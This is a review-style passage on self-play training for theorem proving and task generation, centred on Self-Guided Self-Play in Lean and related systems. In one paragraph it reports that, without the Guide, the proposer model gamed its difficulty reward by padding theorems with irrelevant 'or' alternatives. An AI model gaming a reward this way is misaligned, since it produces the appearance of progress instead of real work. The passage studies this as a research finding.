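In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) use easier problems as steps toward ones that a model can't yet solve. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), works in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The check shows whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

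SGS starts with 3,323 target theorems, most of them converted automatically from existing mathematics problems. In each round, the proposer (the "Conjecturer") writes a related but easier theorem for each target that the solver hasn't yet proved. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem.

A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores each new theorem from 0 to 1. It gives high scores to theorems that are relevant to the target and clearly stated, with a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions. The Guide doesn't learn during self-play. The proposer's reward, before scaling, is

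reward = (1 − pass rate) × Guide's score

The reward is zero if the solver never proves the theorem, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Suppose the solver proves each of two theorems in two of eight attempts. With only a difficulty reward, both would earn 0.75. With the Guide score included, a clean, relevant theorem scored 0.9 earns about 0.68, and a convoluted one scored 0.2 earns 0.15.

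When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the proposer eventually turned to long statements joined by "or". More than 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and its theorems' conclusions were almost ten times as long. A solver can prove "A or B or C" by proving any one of the three, so a proposer can make an easy theorem difficult by hiding it among irrelevant alternatives. Without the Guide, the solver had more problems it could train on but proved fewer targets.

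The Guide had a modest effect on the final result. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved at least once during training, and estimated from it that this share would level off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences smaller than 1.1 points, and this one is only slightly larger, at 1.6 points.

The targets seem to matter more. A version with no Guide and no targets in the proposer's instructions produced many difficult theorems, but did no better than training on the targets alone. Its proposer had the most freedom, and its theorems may well have been new and learnable. Someone who wanted a generally capable mathematician might judge those theorems differently, but this experiment measured progress only on the targets.

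Freezing the proposer also gave worse results than the full system, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote. The solver's attempts have to stay varied too. When the researchers trained the solver with CISPO, which compares groups of attempts much as GRPO does, its attempts became nearly identical. On almost every problem, they then either all passed or all failed, which left the proposer with no reward to learn from.

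### Evidence that easier theorems extend a model's reach

SGS had an estimated limit 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning on the targets alone. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the reinforcement learning run never proved. This comparison favors SGS, because the reinforcement learning run scores zero on those targets by definition and produced about half as many attempts. Even so, SGS proved more than 100 theorems that 4 million attempts without stepping stones had failed to prove.

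Its 7-billion-parameter model also proved more targets than a related 671-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model's total counts any target proved at least once in about 200 rounds of eight attempts, or roughly 1,600 attempts per target, while the larger model had only four attempts per target. The result shows how much long training can achieve with a small model, but it doesn't show that the small model is better at proving theorems.

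Another observation supports the idea of stepping stones. Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 targets that SGS proved and found that, as the solver came closer to proving a target, more of the related theorems were at the right level for training. This would happen if the easier theorems led to the harder one, but also if the solver were just improving at that type of mathematics.

SGS relies on people to shape the Guide's scoring as well as to supply the targets. The researchers read the theorems from a long trial run, noted their faults and instructed the Guide to score theorems with those faults lower. They also fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, mainly because the original model used the required format only 54.7% of the time. The Guide's scores therefore partly reflect the researchers' preferences. Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to be inadequate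 for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the solver improves.

*CompassPlay* instead addresses the same problem by rewarding tasks that move the solver in the same direction as a set of human-written problems. Both systems use a program to check the answers and something else to indicate what is worth learning.

### Where grounding narrows tasks and where it widens them

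Checks narrow the range of tasks by excluding whatever they can't test, while outside material can widen it by helping the proposer generate tasks it otherwise wouldn't. The Absolute Zero Reasoner uses only a check, whereas SPADE combines a weaker check with thousands of documents. Grounding therefore has no single effect on how open-ended self-play is.

For mathematics and programming puzzles, the check probably does little to limit the range or novelty of tasks. Requiring exact answers still allows an unlimited number of tasks, and the proposer's habits limit them more than the checker does. Outside material or a comparison with past tasks can help counter those habits, and in Lean the targets kept the proposer working on something useful.

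Games and other simulated environments seem to benefit most from outside material. Without its corpus, SPADE kept only about 40% of its gain. But some of what was new in the games didn't come from the corpus. The documents showed no trend during the main run, yet the average number of different rewards a game could give rose from 3.7 to 5.8 as the proposer learned to reward partial progress more finely.

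Tasks can also become more complex within a fixed environment. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer explores an environment, declares a task and then carries it out. During training, the average number of subtasks it declared rose from about 0.8 to 2.3, and it spent fewer turns exploring and more on the task. The solver earns partial credit for each subtask, so it can learn from attempts that complete only part of the task. By the end of training, about 22% of its attempts earned no credit, compared with 39% in a version without subtasks.

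Software repair depends more on the supply of repositories. A repository contains problems that a model would be unlikely to invent, but usable repositories are scarce. The shrinking gains in Xiao and colleagues' rerun of Self-play SWE-RL suggest that adding new repositories would help more than finding new ways to introduce bugs into existing ones.

Grounding limits the range and novelty of tasks most in writing, planning and conversation. A system that accepts only short, exact answers excludes most of what makes these tasks difficult. SCOPE admits more of them by having a model write and apply the marking criteria, but this makes the marking less reliable, so the trade-off between range and reliability remains.

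A corpus is also finite, and experiments so far have hardly tested that limit. SPADE's main run on games trained on at most 2,400 environments while drawing on 15,000 documents, so it ended long before it could use them all. SPICE trained long enough to go through its documents about four times, with no sign that it needed more documents. A longer run on a small corpus would show how soon tasks start to repeat again. To tell whether the new tasks were also useful, researchers could track progress on a fixed set of hard problems, as Bailey and colleagues did.
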